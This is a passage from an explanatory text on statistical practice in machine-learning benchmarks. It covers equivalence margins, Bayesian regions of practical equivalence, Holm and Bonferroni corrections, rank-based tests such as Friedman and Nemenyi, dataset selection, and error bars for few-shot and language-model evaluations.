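*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies whether language models can report on their own computation, takes another approach. It uses more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance, so it reports the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would succeed. For a gap between two methods, this margin is the absolute gap plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.86 points for UCF101 and 1.42 for aircraft. Readers still have to decide how large a difference matters to them before they can compare it with this margin.

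### How many tasks does a tie take?

Establishing a tie takes slightly more data than detecting a gap of the same size. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test requires about

$$n = \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

shared tasks, where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. For separate sets of tasks, replace $\sigma_\Delta^2$ with $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of each method's scores. With a spread of 10 points and a one-point margin, this gives 1,713 tasks per method, the figure in Lakens's table for the same ratio. With shared tasks and a correlation of 0.675, it falls to about 560, so a standard 600-task evaluation is just large enough. Halving the margin multiplies the number by four.

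These figures assume the methods are exactly equal. If the true gap is half a point, showing that it is below one point takes about 1,600 shared tasks.

Experiments that are too small can rarely show that two methods are equivalent. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an earlier study that had failed to show equivalence with two training runs per method. Even if the methods had been identical, the study would have had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. It needed about 12 runs per method, or 42 if the true gap equalled the observed one. Both run counts are rough, because two runs give a very poor estimate of the variation between runs.

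An equivalence test on tasks that reuse images applies only to those images, as does any closed interval. On the bird dataset, two methods had equal scores on every task, so the interval for their difference has zero width and would fit inside any margin. But Knopov and Shvai count such cases as failures to establish equivalence.

### The Bayesian version

Benavoli and colleagues prefer to estimate directly the probability that one classifier is better. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution over the gaps considered plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it into a posterior. The analyst then chooses a region of practical equivalence, the range of gaps treated as too small to matter, and reports how much of the posterior lies below, inside and above it. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) sets this region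 at one accuracy point in either direction.

Applied to the FewTrans results with a standard prior that favours no particular gap, this gives the following probabilities, calculated from the printed p-values.

| Dataset | LoRA better by more than a point | Within one point | Full fine-tuning better by more than a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Textures | 55% | 45% | under 0.1% |
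| Aircraft | 17% | 82% | 1% |
| UCF101 | 2% | 98% | 0.1% |

Textures and aircraft are both "not significant" in the original table, but a difference of practical size is much more probable on textures. These probabilities depend on which region of differences the analyst counts as a tie, and no choice is uniquely correct. They also depend on the prior. With 50 tasks per dataset, a prior concentrated on small gaps between fine-tuning methods would pull the texture estimate towards zero and make a tie more probable.

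## What changes when many methods and datasets are compared at once?

Few-shot papers rarely compare just two methods on one dataset. Meta-Dataset (Triantafillou et al., 2019) compared seven methods on ten datasets. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so testing every pair on every dataset takes 210 comparisons. If all seven methods were equally good on every dataset, tests at the 0.05 level would give about ten significant differences by chance.

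### How quickly false positives accumulate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons. For $m$ independent tests at the 0.05 level it is $1-0.95^m$, or 66% for 21 tests. Comparing seven methods in pairs also takes 21 tests, but they aren't independent, because a method that scores well by chance will look better than several others at once. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and the rate for seven equally good methods is lower, about 44%.

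| Equally good methods | Pairs | Average number of false positives on one dataset | Chance of at least one on one dataset | Chance of at least one over ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 12% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 29% | 97% |
| 7 | 21 | 1.05 | 44% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 21 pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

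Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all the remaining ones are ties.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) works through an example comparing a decision-tree program with fixed settings against three versions with tuned settings on 14 datasets.

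| Tuned setting | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Verdict | Holm threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf size and pruning | 0.016 | 0.017 | better | 0.017 | better |
| Leaf size only | 0.019 | 0.017 | tie | 0.025 | better |
| Pruning only | 0.607 | 0.017 | tie | 0.050 | tie |

Holm's looser thresholds still keep the chance of marking any equal pair as different to at most 5%. Suppose $m_0$ of the compared pairs are really equal. When the procedure first marks one of them as different, every pair it has already marked really does differ. At least $m_0$ pairs therefore remain, including the one being marked, so the threshold at that point is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ equal pairs has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

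The Holm correction would change one result in the FewTrans comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA. Four of the ten printed p-values are below 0.05, but the one for satellite photographs, 0.0092, is above its corrected threshold of 0.0071, so only three differences remain significant.

Corrections make real differences harder to detect. With the Bonferroni threshold for 21 pairs, a test needs about 1.9 times as many tasks as an uncorrected test to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. With the threshold for all 210 comparisons, it needs about 2.6 times as many. Demšar therefore advises researchers who only want to know whether a new method beats existing ones to test only the pairs that include the new method. With six existing methods, this means six comparisons instead of 21, and about 1.5 times as many tasks as an uncorrected test.

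### Meta-Dataset's ranking rule

Triantafillou and colleagues proposed summarising a benchmark by each method's average rank over the datasets. On each dataset, the most accurate method gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Two methods tie if the difference between their mean accuracies is not significant at the 95% confidence level. Tied methods share the average of their ranks, so two methods tied for first both get 1.5.

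This works only if ties form separate groups, and they don't always. Three of the seven methods had these results on Traffic Signs after training on ImageNet alone:

- **Proto-MAML**, their own method, which starts from class prototypes and then adjusts the network on the support set: 48.83 ± 1.09.
- **Matching Networks**, which label a query image by its similarity to each support image: 47.80 ± 1.14.
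- **Prototypical Networks**: 47.12 ± 1.10.

With an unpaired test, the difference between any two of these methods is significant only if the gap is at least about 1.6 points. Proto-MAML leads Matching Networks by 1.03 points, and Matching Networks leads Prototypical Networks by 0.68, so both pairs are ties. But Proto-MAML leads Prototypical Networks by 1.71 points, which is significant (p = 0.03).

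The three methods occupy places 3 to 5, and the rule does not determine which of them tie. The published ranks are 3.5, 3.5 and 5, which tie Matching Networks with the method above. Tying Matching Networks with the method below instead would give 3, 4.5 and 4.5. A tie among all three would give each a rank of 4, although the first and last differ significantly.

The same situation arises in three of the 20 rows of the published results, and in all three the middle method shares the higher rank. Unpaired tests calculated from the printed half-widths, with groups formed from the top, reproduce all 140 published ranks. Forming groups from the bottom changes the average ranks slightly. Among the networks trained on all datasets, Matching Networks have a published average rank of 4.95, ahead of a nearest-neighbour classifier with 5.05, but grouping from the bottom reverses their order, with 5.05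 and 5.00.

Demšar objects to counting only the significant wins when comparing methods across datasets. He imagines an algorithm that beats another on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. The count of significant wins would be zero, even though chance could not plausibly explain all 1,000 wins. Meta-Dataset's tie rule also discards this kind of evidence, because it gives both methods the same rank whenever the test is inconclusive.

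### The dataset as the unit

A claim that one method is generally better also covers datasets outside the benchmark. Demšar therefore uses one score per method per dataset and treats the number of datasets as the sample size. Running more tasks per dataset makes each score more precise but doesn't increase the sample size.

Whether a lead is significant can depend on whether the datasets are treated as fixed or as a random sample. In the ImageNet-only results, Proto-MAML has a mean accuracy of 57.5% over the ten datasets, and the baseline that fine-tunes on each support set has 57.0%, a gap of 0.56 points before rounding. If only the tasks are random, the reported half-widths give a 95% interval of 0.56 ± 0.49, so the lead is significant. If the ten datasets are a sample from all the datasets of interest, the interval is 0.56 ± 6.8, which includes zero. Proto-MAML trails by 18 points on Traffic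 Signs and leads by 11 on birds, so ten datasets can't establish which method would do better on another dataset.

A benchmark with more datasets has the same problem. *Meta-Album* (Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues, 2023) tested five methods on 30 datasets with 1,800 tasks each. The confidence intervals for the accuracies pooled over all datasets have half-widths of about 0.15 points. Demšar's procedure instead ranks the methods on each dataset and treats the dataset as the unit. Two methods' average ranks, which can range from 1 to 5, would then have to be 1.1 apart to differ significantly. Even 30 may overstate the sample size, since the datasets come from ten domains, three from each. For example, the same program generated all three datasets of printed characters.

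### Friedman, Nemenyi and Wilcoxon

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which asks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if all methods were equally good. With $k$ methods, $N$ datasets and average ranks $R_j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

In Meta-Dataset's ImageNet-only results, the seven methods have average ranks of 1.85, 2.65, 2.9, 3.7, 4.65, 5.7 and 6.55, which give a Friedman statistic of 37.6. This is above 12.6, the 5% significance threshold for seven methods, so at least some of them differ.

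To find out which ones, the Nemenyi test sets a single critical difference for all pairs:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The constant $q$ grows with the number of methods to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. For seven methods it is 2.949, so the critical difference over ten datasets is 2.85 places in average rank. Proto-MAML and Matching Networks are only 2.80 places apart, so they count as tied. Yet Proto-MAML was more accurate on all ten datasets, and nine of those leads are significant when the test is run on tasks.

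This verdict is due to the tie rule. When methods are ranked directly by accuracy instead, the average rank is 1.9 for Proto-MAML and 4.9 for Matching Networks, and the difference of 3.0 places is significant.

For comparing two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, applied to one difference per dataset, over the t-test because differences across datasets are often far from normal. If one method wins on all ten datasets, the p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.00195, just below the first Holm threshold of 0.0024 for the 21 pairs among seven methods. Adding an eighth method would make 28 pairs and lower the first threshold to 0.0018, so no pair could be significant, even if one method won on every dataset.

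### How other methods affect a rank

Another weakness of average ranks is that the Nemenyi test's result for two methods depends on which other methods are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) demonstrates this with several examples. In one, hidden naive Bayes and naive Bayes, two standard classifiers, differ significantly on 54 datasets when two particular classifiers are also compared. If one of those two is replaced, the difference is no longer significant, although the accuracies of hidden naive Bayes and naive Bayes have not changed.

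A researcher can produce such a difference unintentionally by including weaker variants of a new method, as few-shot papers often do to show which parts of the method matter. Suppose the new method and an older rival each win on 10 of 20 datasets. The researcher adds three variants that are always slightly worse than the new method but beat the rival whenever the new method does. When the rival wins, it ranks first and the new method second. When the new method wins, the variants come next and the rival ranks fifth. The new method's average rank is 1.5 and the rival's is 3.0. This gap is larger than the critical difference of about 1.4, so it counts as significant.

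Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods with the Wilcoxon test or a sign test, which counts wins, and then correcting for the number of pairs. For the two naive Bayes classifiers, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of the other methods' accuracies, though the number of methods still affects the corrected threshold.

Ranks also don't reflect the size of a win. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) proposes multiplying each rank by a weight that grows as a method's score approaches the worst score on that dataset. In one of its synthetic examples, method A wins on 20 datasets by 45 points and method B wins on 20 others by one point. Ordinary ranks don't separate the methods, but A is ahead on weighted ranks.

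The weights make the dependence on other methods worse. On Traffic Signs, Prototypical Networks rank fifth in accuracy, with a weighted rank of about 12. Leaving out the least accurate of the seven methods raises that weighted rank to about 44, because the next-worst method scores much closer to Prototypical Networks.

### A competition and a plant-disease study

Two published designs handle these problems in opposite ways. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) reprints the proposal for a few-shot competition at NeurIPS 2022. Entrants' programs had to learn tasks from ten datasets that few-shot researchers had not used before. The organisers planned to report 95% intervals and to resample the tasks to see how stable the ranking was, but both were "only indicative" and could not be used to declare a tie. The highest score would win, with the earlier submission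 winning if scores were equal.

Ranking entrants by score is a reasonable rule for a prize because it always gives a consistent order. Statistical tests can find no clear difference between A and B or between B and C, yet find that A beats C. But luck may decide between nearly equal entrants when they are ranked by score, so a win by a small margin is weak evidence that the winner's method is better.

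The organisers controlled another source of false positives by allowing only one submission in the final phase. Escalante and colleagues describe repeated submissions to a visible leaderboard as a multiple-testing problem. If a team submits 20 equally good versions, each score has a half-width of 0.8 points, and the errors are independent, the best score will be about 0.76 points too high on average. The same paper reports that overfitting to the leaderboard seems to have largely disappeared since competitions began using a separate final test.

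*Meta-Learning Guided Pruning for Few-Shot Plant Pathology on Edge Devices* uses a strict Bonferroni threshold of 0.00037 to correct for 135 comparisons, which come from five methods, three numbers of shots, three levels of compression and three test protocols. But it treats 1,000 tasks sampled with replacement as independent because support and query images never overlap within a task, even though different tasks can share images.

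A stricter threshold doesn't solve that problem, because it accounts only for chance in which tasks are drawn. Suppose, as in the earlier example of paired tests, that the gap between two equally good methods varies across test sets with a standard deviation of half a point. With 1,000 shared tasks, about 11% of such comparisons would have a p-value below 0.00037, roughly 300 times the intended rate.

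The printed corrections also don't match the stated method. When the study compares its way of choosing which parts of a network to remove with removing the smallest weights, it reports a raw p-value of 0.0008 and an adjusted value of 0.024, which is 30 times the raw value. The stated correction multiplies by 135, which would give 0.108. That is above 0.05, although the study reports that every comparison remains significant.

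Even the uncorrected p-value of 0.0008 is doubtful. The reported effect size for this comparison is 0.92, which over 1,000 paired tasks would put the gap between the methods at least 14 standard errors from zero, however their scores are correlated. The p-value would then be far smaller than 0.0008, and no correction for multiple comparisons would change the conclusion. The reported p-value probably comes from far fewer scores.

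### Choosing datasets and averaging over them

A correction for multiple comparisons can only account for the comparisons that researchers report. If they test ten datasets and publish results for three, the choice of those three can decide which method looks better. The Meta-Dataset results for networks trained on ImageNet show how much this choice can matter.

| Method | Average rank | Mean accuracy, all ten datasets | Mean accuracy without Traffic Signs | Mean accuracy on aircraft, textures and Traffic Signs |
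|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-MAML | 1.85 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 57.1 |
| Prototypical Networks | 2.65 | 56.1 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 2.9 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 68.2 |

A paper that reported only the three datasets in the last column could truthfully claim an 11-point lead for fine-tuning over Proto-MAML. Fine-tuning has a higher mean accuracy than Proto-MAML in 55 of the 120 possible choices of three datasets from the ten. Researchers may choose datasets in good faith because they suit the problem their method was designed for, but the effect on the comparison is the same.

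Demšar simulated this kind of selection by drawing sets of ten from 40 real datasets, making a dataset more likely to be chosen the more it favoured one algorithm. By raising this bias, he could increase the measured difference between two algorithms without changing either. He notes that selecting datasets this way in a real evaluation would be cheating. Fixing the list of datasets before running any method, as benchmarks such as Meta-Dataset do, prevents such selection.

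The second and third places in the table also depend on how the results are combined. Fine-tuning is second by mean accuracy but third by average rank. Its second place comes entirely from Traffic Signs, where it leads Prototypical Networks by almost 20 points. In a mean, one large win can make up for many small losses, while an average rank treats a 20-point win and a 2-point win the same if no other method falls between them.

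Demšar considers mean accuracy across datasets meaningless if the accuracies aren't comparable, but accepts it for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals. It does have a clear meaning for a user who will face the benchmark's datasets equally often, because it is the accuracy they should expect on their next task. Most users don't need to recognise fungi, traffic signs and handwritten characters in equal proportions, so the results on the datasets closest to their own problem are more useful to them than a summary of all the datasets.

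## Should machine-learning benchmarks rely on significance tests at all?

Most benchmark papers already omit significance tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Papers usually print the highest score in bold and call that method the best, even though one method can score highest when all are equally good. If one method is truly half a point better, and each is tested on a separate set of 600 tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the worse method scores higher about 19% of the time.

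Few critics of significance testing defend that practice. Most want researchers to report intervals, effect sizes or probabilities instead of p-values. The dispute is therefore about which statistics to use, and about errors that no statistic can detect.

### The case for testing

Some significance tests are unreliable. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) measured how often five tests found a difference between two learning algorithms when none existed. Two widely used tests gave so many false positives in some situations that he advised against ever using them. One of them repeatedly splits a dataset at random into training and test parts, then runs a paired t-test on the scores. The splits share many examples, so their scores aren't independent. Few-shot tasks that reuse images have the same problem.

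Dietterich found that when an algorithm can be trained only once, only McNemar's test keeps false positives acceptably low. For algorithms that can be trained ten times, he recommended a new test that splits the data in half five times, each time training on one half, testing on the other, and then swapping them. Alpaydin (1998), in *Combined 5x2cv F-Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that the new test's result could change with factors that shouldn't affect it, and proposed a version with fewer false positives and more power.

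Dietterich also distinguishes choosing a finished classifier, such as one built into a blood-cell analyser, from choosing a learning algorithm, such as a mail filter that keeps learning what each user considers junk. A few-shot method is like the mail filter, because it learns from a new support set in every task. Learning from a few images takes little computation, so few-shot researchers can repeat it hundreds of times.

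Language researchers often had the opposite problem, with experiments too small to detect real improvements. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests. For each test, they estimated how large an improvement over the best model had to be for researchers to detect it 80% of the time, and compared that with the average improvement papers claimed.

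| Test | Test items | Best accuracy in 2020 | Improvement detected 80% of the time | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 |
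| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On WNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, the best model made about eight mistakes, and a new model would have had to correct nearly all of them for a test to detect the improvement reliably. Most of the papers claiming improvements reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the claimed improvements would have been significant. They advise researchers to enlarge or retire test sets that are too small to show typical improvements. Harder benchmarks have since replaced GLUE, but some are small too, such as HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems.

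Retraining a model can change its score. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues trained models on five problems, with 200 runs for each source of variation. Resampling the data changed the scores most, while changing the random initial weights usually caused less than half as much variance. The total variation was about as large as typical published improvements.

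They also showed that repeated runs can be worth much less than they seem. Suppose a researcher tunes a model once and then trains it $k$ times with the same settings. The shared choices give the scores a correlation $\rho$, so the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

When runs are correlated, averaging more of them soon stops adding much precision. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred runs are about as precise as two independent ones. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the initial weights, a hundred runs were at most about as precise as two runs with everything varied, including the tuning. Varying the data split and the other random choices as well, but not the tuning, lowers the correlation. Depending on the problem, a hundred such runs were as precise as between two and a hundred independent ones, and they took 21 hours, compared with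 1,070 for a hundred independent runs.

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, papers often ranked methods by average scores without any measure of uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues responded in 2021 with rliable, a software library that computes bootstrap intervals for results on a whole benchmark. Arawjo notes that such tools assume large benchmarks and users who already know statistics, while many people now write their own small tests. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, many evaluations still treat language models as if they always gave the same answer.

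### Error bars for language models

Researchers usually test a language model on a list of questions and report the share it answers correctly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats those questions as a random draw from a larger, unseen pool, so the resulting interval estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

Questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong. Miller's standard error adds up the deviations from the mean within each group before squaring them, so errors that occur together count for more:

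$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the mean score, and $n$ is the number of questions. On DROP, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Few-shot tasks that reuse images are harder to correct because they don't form separate groups, since a task can share one photograph with a second task and a different photograph with a third.

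Miller also recommends comparing two models by their differences on each question and publishing the correlation between their scores, which few-shot tables usually omit. In Miller's example, the two models' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, which halves the variance of the difference. Miller gives the reduction as a third, which is an arithmetic error. With the correct figure, detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time takes about 730 questions, not the 969 given in the paper.

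Both numbers assume that researchers can see the probability a model gives to the correct answer. If they record only one sampled answer per question, they need about 3,600 questions because the answers vary randomly. Detecting a one-point gap takes nine times as many.

Benchmarks are often small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formulas fail on small benchmarks because they rely on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many independent scores is nearly normally distributed. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the test has 30 questions. The model answers all 30 correctly 21% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval then has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. Overall, the interval contains the true accuracy in only about 78% of such experiments.

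The Wilson interval does much better in this example, at about 94%. It includes every accuracy that a test would not reject, and calculates the spread from the accuracy being tested rather than the observed score. Arawjo simulated many kinds of interval with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single set of right-or-wrong scores. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. When two models answered the same right-or-wrong questions, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 questions. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff would rule out the few-shot comparison on textures, which had seven tasks with no shared images.

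Some recent work still judges differences by whether intervals overlap. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five language models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt and no change to the models' weights. They write in a caption that separate intervals indicate reliable differences and overlapping ones indicate uncertainty.

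Dwivedi and Soni also ran permutation tests, but these probably ignored the fact that the model sorted the same 200 articles with and without examples. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score rose from 84.5 with no examples to 89.7 with eight, with a p-value of 0.12. An unpaired test calculated from the printed intervals gives a similar value, about 0.10. A paired test would give about 0.02 if the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5. They estimate that detecting gains of this size takes at least 700 articles, but pairing would roughly halve that number.

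Their intervals also don't account for the choice of examples. For each number of examples, they appear to have used one fixed set for all 200 articles. In few-shot image classification, that would be one task with 200 queries. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 90.7 with no examples to 63.5 with two, with a p-value below 0.0001. This is strong evidence that this particular two-example prompt was worse than the prompt with no examples, but much weaker evidence that two examples are generally worse than none, because another pair might have given a different result.

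Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, reviews intervals, tests and ways to combine human and synthetic labels, and concludes that the field still has no unified methodology for these evaluations.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reprints the question on statistics, which asks for suitable error bars or "other appropriate information about the statistical significance of the experiments". *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints the guidance on how to answer it. Authors should state:

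- which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the data split or the initial weights
- how they calculated the bars, and under what assumptions
- whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

The guidance also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

The checklist does not require a significance test. Authors can answer "yes" if the results behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or tests, and they can choose which sources of variation to cover. A few-shot paper that reports 79.59 ± 0.52 and explains that this covers 600 random tasks from a fixed test set can comply, even though the interval leaves out the uncertainty about new images.

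There seems to be no published count of how many NeurIPS papers follow this guidance. The closest figure is the 16% above, the share of 445 benchmark papers that ran any statistical test, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. The post also reports that AI developers who plot error bars almost always plot standard errors.

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, while Arawjo prefers 95% intervals, arguing that standard errors encourage overconfident conclusions. The choice matters little in a table, since readers can multiply the standard error by 1.96 to get the margin of a 95% interval. It matters more in a plot, where readers compare error bars by eye and the shorter standard-error bars are less likely to overlap.

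### Are any two methods exactly equal?

A common objection to significance tests is that the null hypothesis is always false. Two different methods will almost never have exactly the same accuracy, so a test with enough tasks will find a difference. Bouthillier and colleagues accept this point.

A significance test can still show whether there is enough data to tell which method is better. If one method is truly better, even slightly, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level will find the wrong one significantly better in less than 2.5% of experiments. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 points and the differences between the two methods' scores on the same tasks have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 600 tasks, the measured difference is significant in only about 6% of experiments, and about one in five of those significant results puts the wrong method ahead. With 10,000 tasks, it is significant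 in about 24% of experiments, and fewer than one in 300 of those results put the wrong method ahead.

The objection is stronger when researchers treat "significant" as a synonym for "important", a problem that margins of equivalence address.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

A threshold also turns nearly identical evidence into opposite verdicts, as it nearly did in the comparison of two classifiers on fungi photographs.

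Arawjo's software emphasizes intervals and effect sizes over p-values. It plots each interval as a band that fades in steps from the 68% to the 99% level. It omits the dot for the mean because a dot encourages readers to see the result as a yes or a no. But the software also groups methods that are statistically tied, which brings back a threshold.

Researchers sometimes need a yes-or-no answer, for example when a competition has one prize or a developer can deploy only one model. Choosing a significance test in advance limits how often they mistake noise for a real difference. Replacing p-values with intervals doesn't remove the threshold if readers then check whether the intervals overlap.

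### Benchmarks are not random samples

The formulas for confidence intervals assume that benchmark questions are drawn at random from a larger pool, which Miller calls hypothetical, but people usually choose the questions deliberately. Dobriban gives the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its six problems a year make good test questions because a committee selects them to be new, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

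This objection affects few-shot learning less than it affects most benchmarks. A computer draws the tasks at random from a fixed set of images, so the closed interval has a literal meaning. The objection still applies to claims about new images or classes, because people chose which photographs and categories went into the dataset.

For a list of questions, the interval estimates how much the score would change if the authors wrote another benchmark in the same way. A lead too small to survive that change is weak evidence that one model is better. The estimate can be too large, because authors who always include the same number of questions on each topic would produce benchmarks that vary less than random samples. The interval can also miss the most important problem, which is that users may ask different kinds of questions from those in the benchmark. In that case, it can be very narrow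 around an accuracy that none of them will see.

### Unequal tuning

A significance test can't correct an unfair comparison. Fine-tuning a network requires choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier studies for choosing them on a large labelled validation set from the target dataset, or for using defaults chosen separately for each dataset. Someone with one labelled image per class would have no such validation set.

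The effect of hyperparameters on accuracy can be much larger than the sampling error. On one 1-shot task with satellite photographs, changing the hyperparameters moved accuracy between about 20% and more than 60%. The best settings also changed between tasks, and across ten tasks from that dataset, the best learning rate for the main network varied by a factor of 25.

Luo and colleagues also averaged nine combinations of learning rates over 50 tasks on two datasets.

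| Dataset | Worst setting | Average setting | Best setting | All nine settings combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 42.5% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Aircraft | 60.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 63.4% |

If a researcher carefully tuned a new method on EuroSAT but ran an identical method at an average setting for comparison, the new method would lead by 11 points. The lead would very probably be significant in a paired test, and running more tasks would only make the p-value smaller.

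The last column of the table shows the method Luo and colleagues propose. It trains one classifier for each setting in a range, averages the classifiers' scores for each class, and predicts the class with the highest average. The range comes from a separate dataset, so the method needs no extra labels. Cross-validation, the usual way to tune without a validation set, is impossible with one example per class because there is nothing to hold out.

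Combining settings takes at least nine times as much training. On aircraft, the combination beats the best single setting by 1.5 points, so part of its score comes from combining several classifiers, a gain that someone who trains only one would not get.

Tuning affects a comparison much less when both methods get the same thorough search than when one is tuned more than the other. Bouthillier and colleagues gave each search up to 200 trials and found that results varied about as much between repeated searches as between different initial weights.

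Researchers can also change a result by tuning for a different goal. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for predicting the time until an event such as death. They tuned each method once for ranking cases correctly, once for accurate probabilities and once for accurate times. The models' time predictions beat a simple baseline only about half the time when tuned for either of the first two goals, but 72% of the time when tuned for accurate times.

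Scoring can also introduce errors. Dwivedi and Soni's first scoring program misread many of Llama 3.3 70B's answers. Correcting it raised the model's F1 score with five examples from 25.6 to 78.5, a much larger change than the half-width of the corrected score's interval, which is about 6 points.

Many researchers now use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader can have a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests run directly on such grades gave too many false positives. For several measures of agreement, the problem was worst when the grader agreed with people at 0.80 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, possibly because little random noise was left to hide a small, consistent bias. Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, which estimates the grader's bias from a small random sample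 of human grades.

### The Bayesian alternative

In a tutorial published in a journal in 2017, Benavoli and colleagues argued for replacing significance tests with Bayesian analysis. If the prior favours no particular gap between the methods and the mean difference is nearly normal, the Bayesian calculation uses the same numbers as a t-test. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 then corresponds to a 97.5% probability that the higher-scoring method is better.

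Bayesian analysis therefore mainly lets researchers say different things about a result and use a more informative prior. They still need a threshold. If they call a method better whenever its probability of being better exceeds 95%, they will find a difference in 10% of comparisons between equal methods, twice the usual rate.

Bayesian models are more useful when a benchmark varies several things at once. Dening and colleagues ran ten methods on 49 datasets with three tuning goals. Their model estimates the effects of the method, the tuning goal and the type of dataset, and gives each dataset its own baseline so that easy datasets don't distort the comparison. They found that deep-learning methods improve with more data but do worse when each case has more measurements than there are cases, which an overall ranking would not show.

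Researchers also disagree about how well Bayesian intervals work in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend them for small language-model benchmarks. Arawjo tested their method for comparing two models on the same right-or-wrong questions and found that a simple non-Bayesian interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives.
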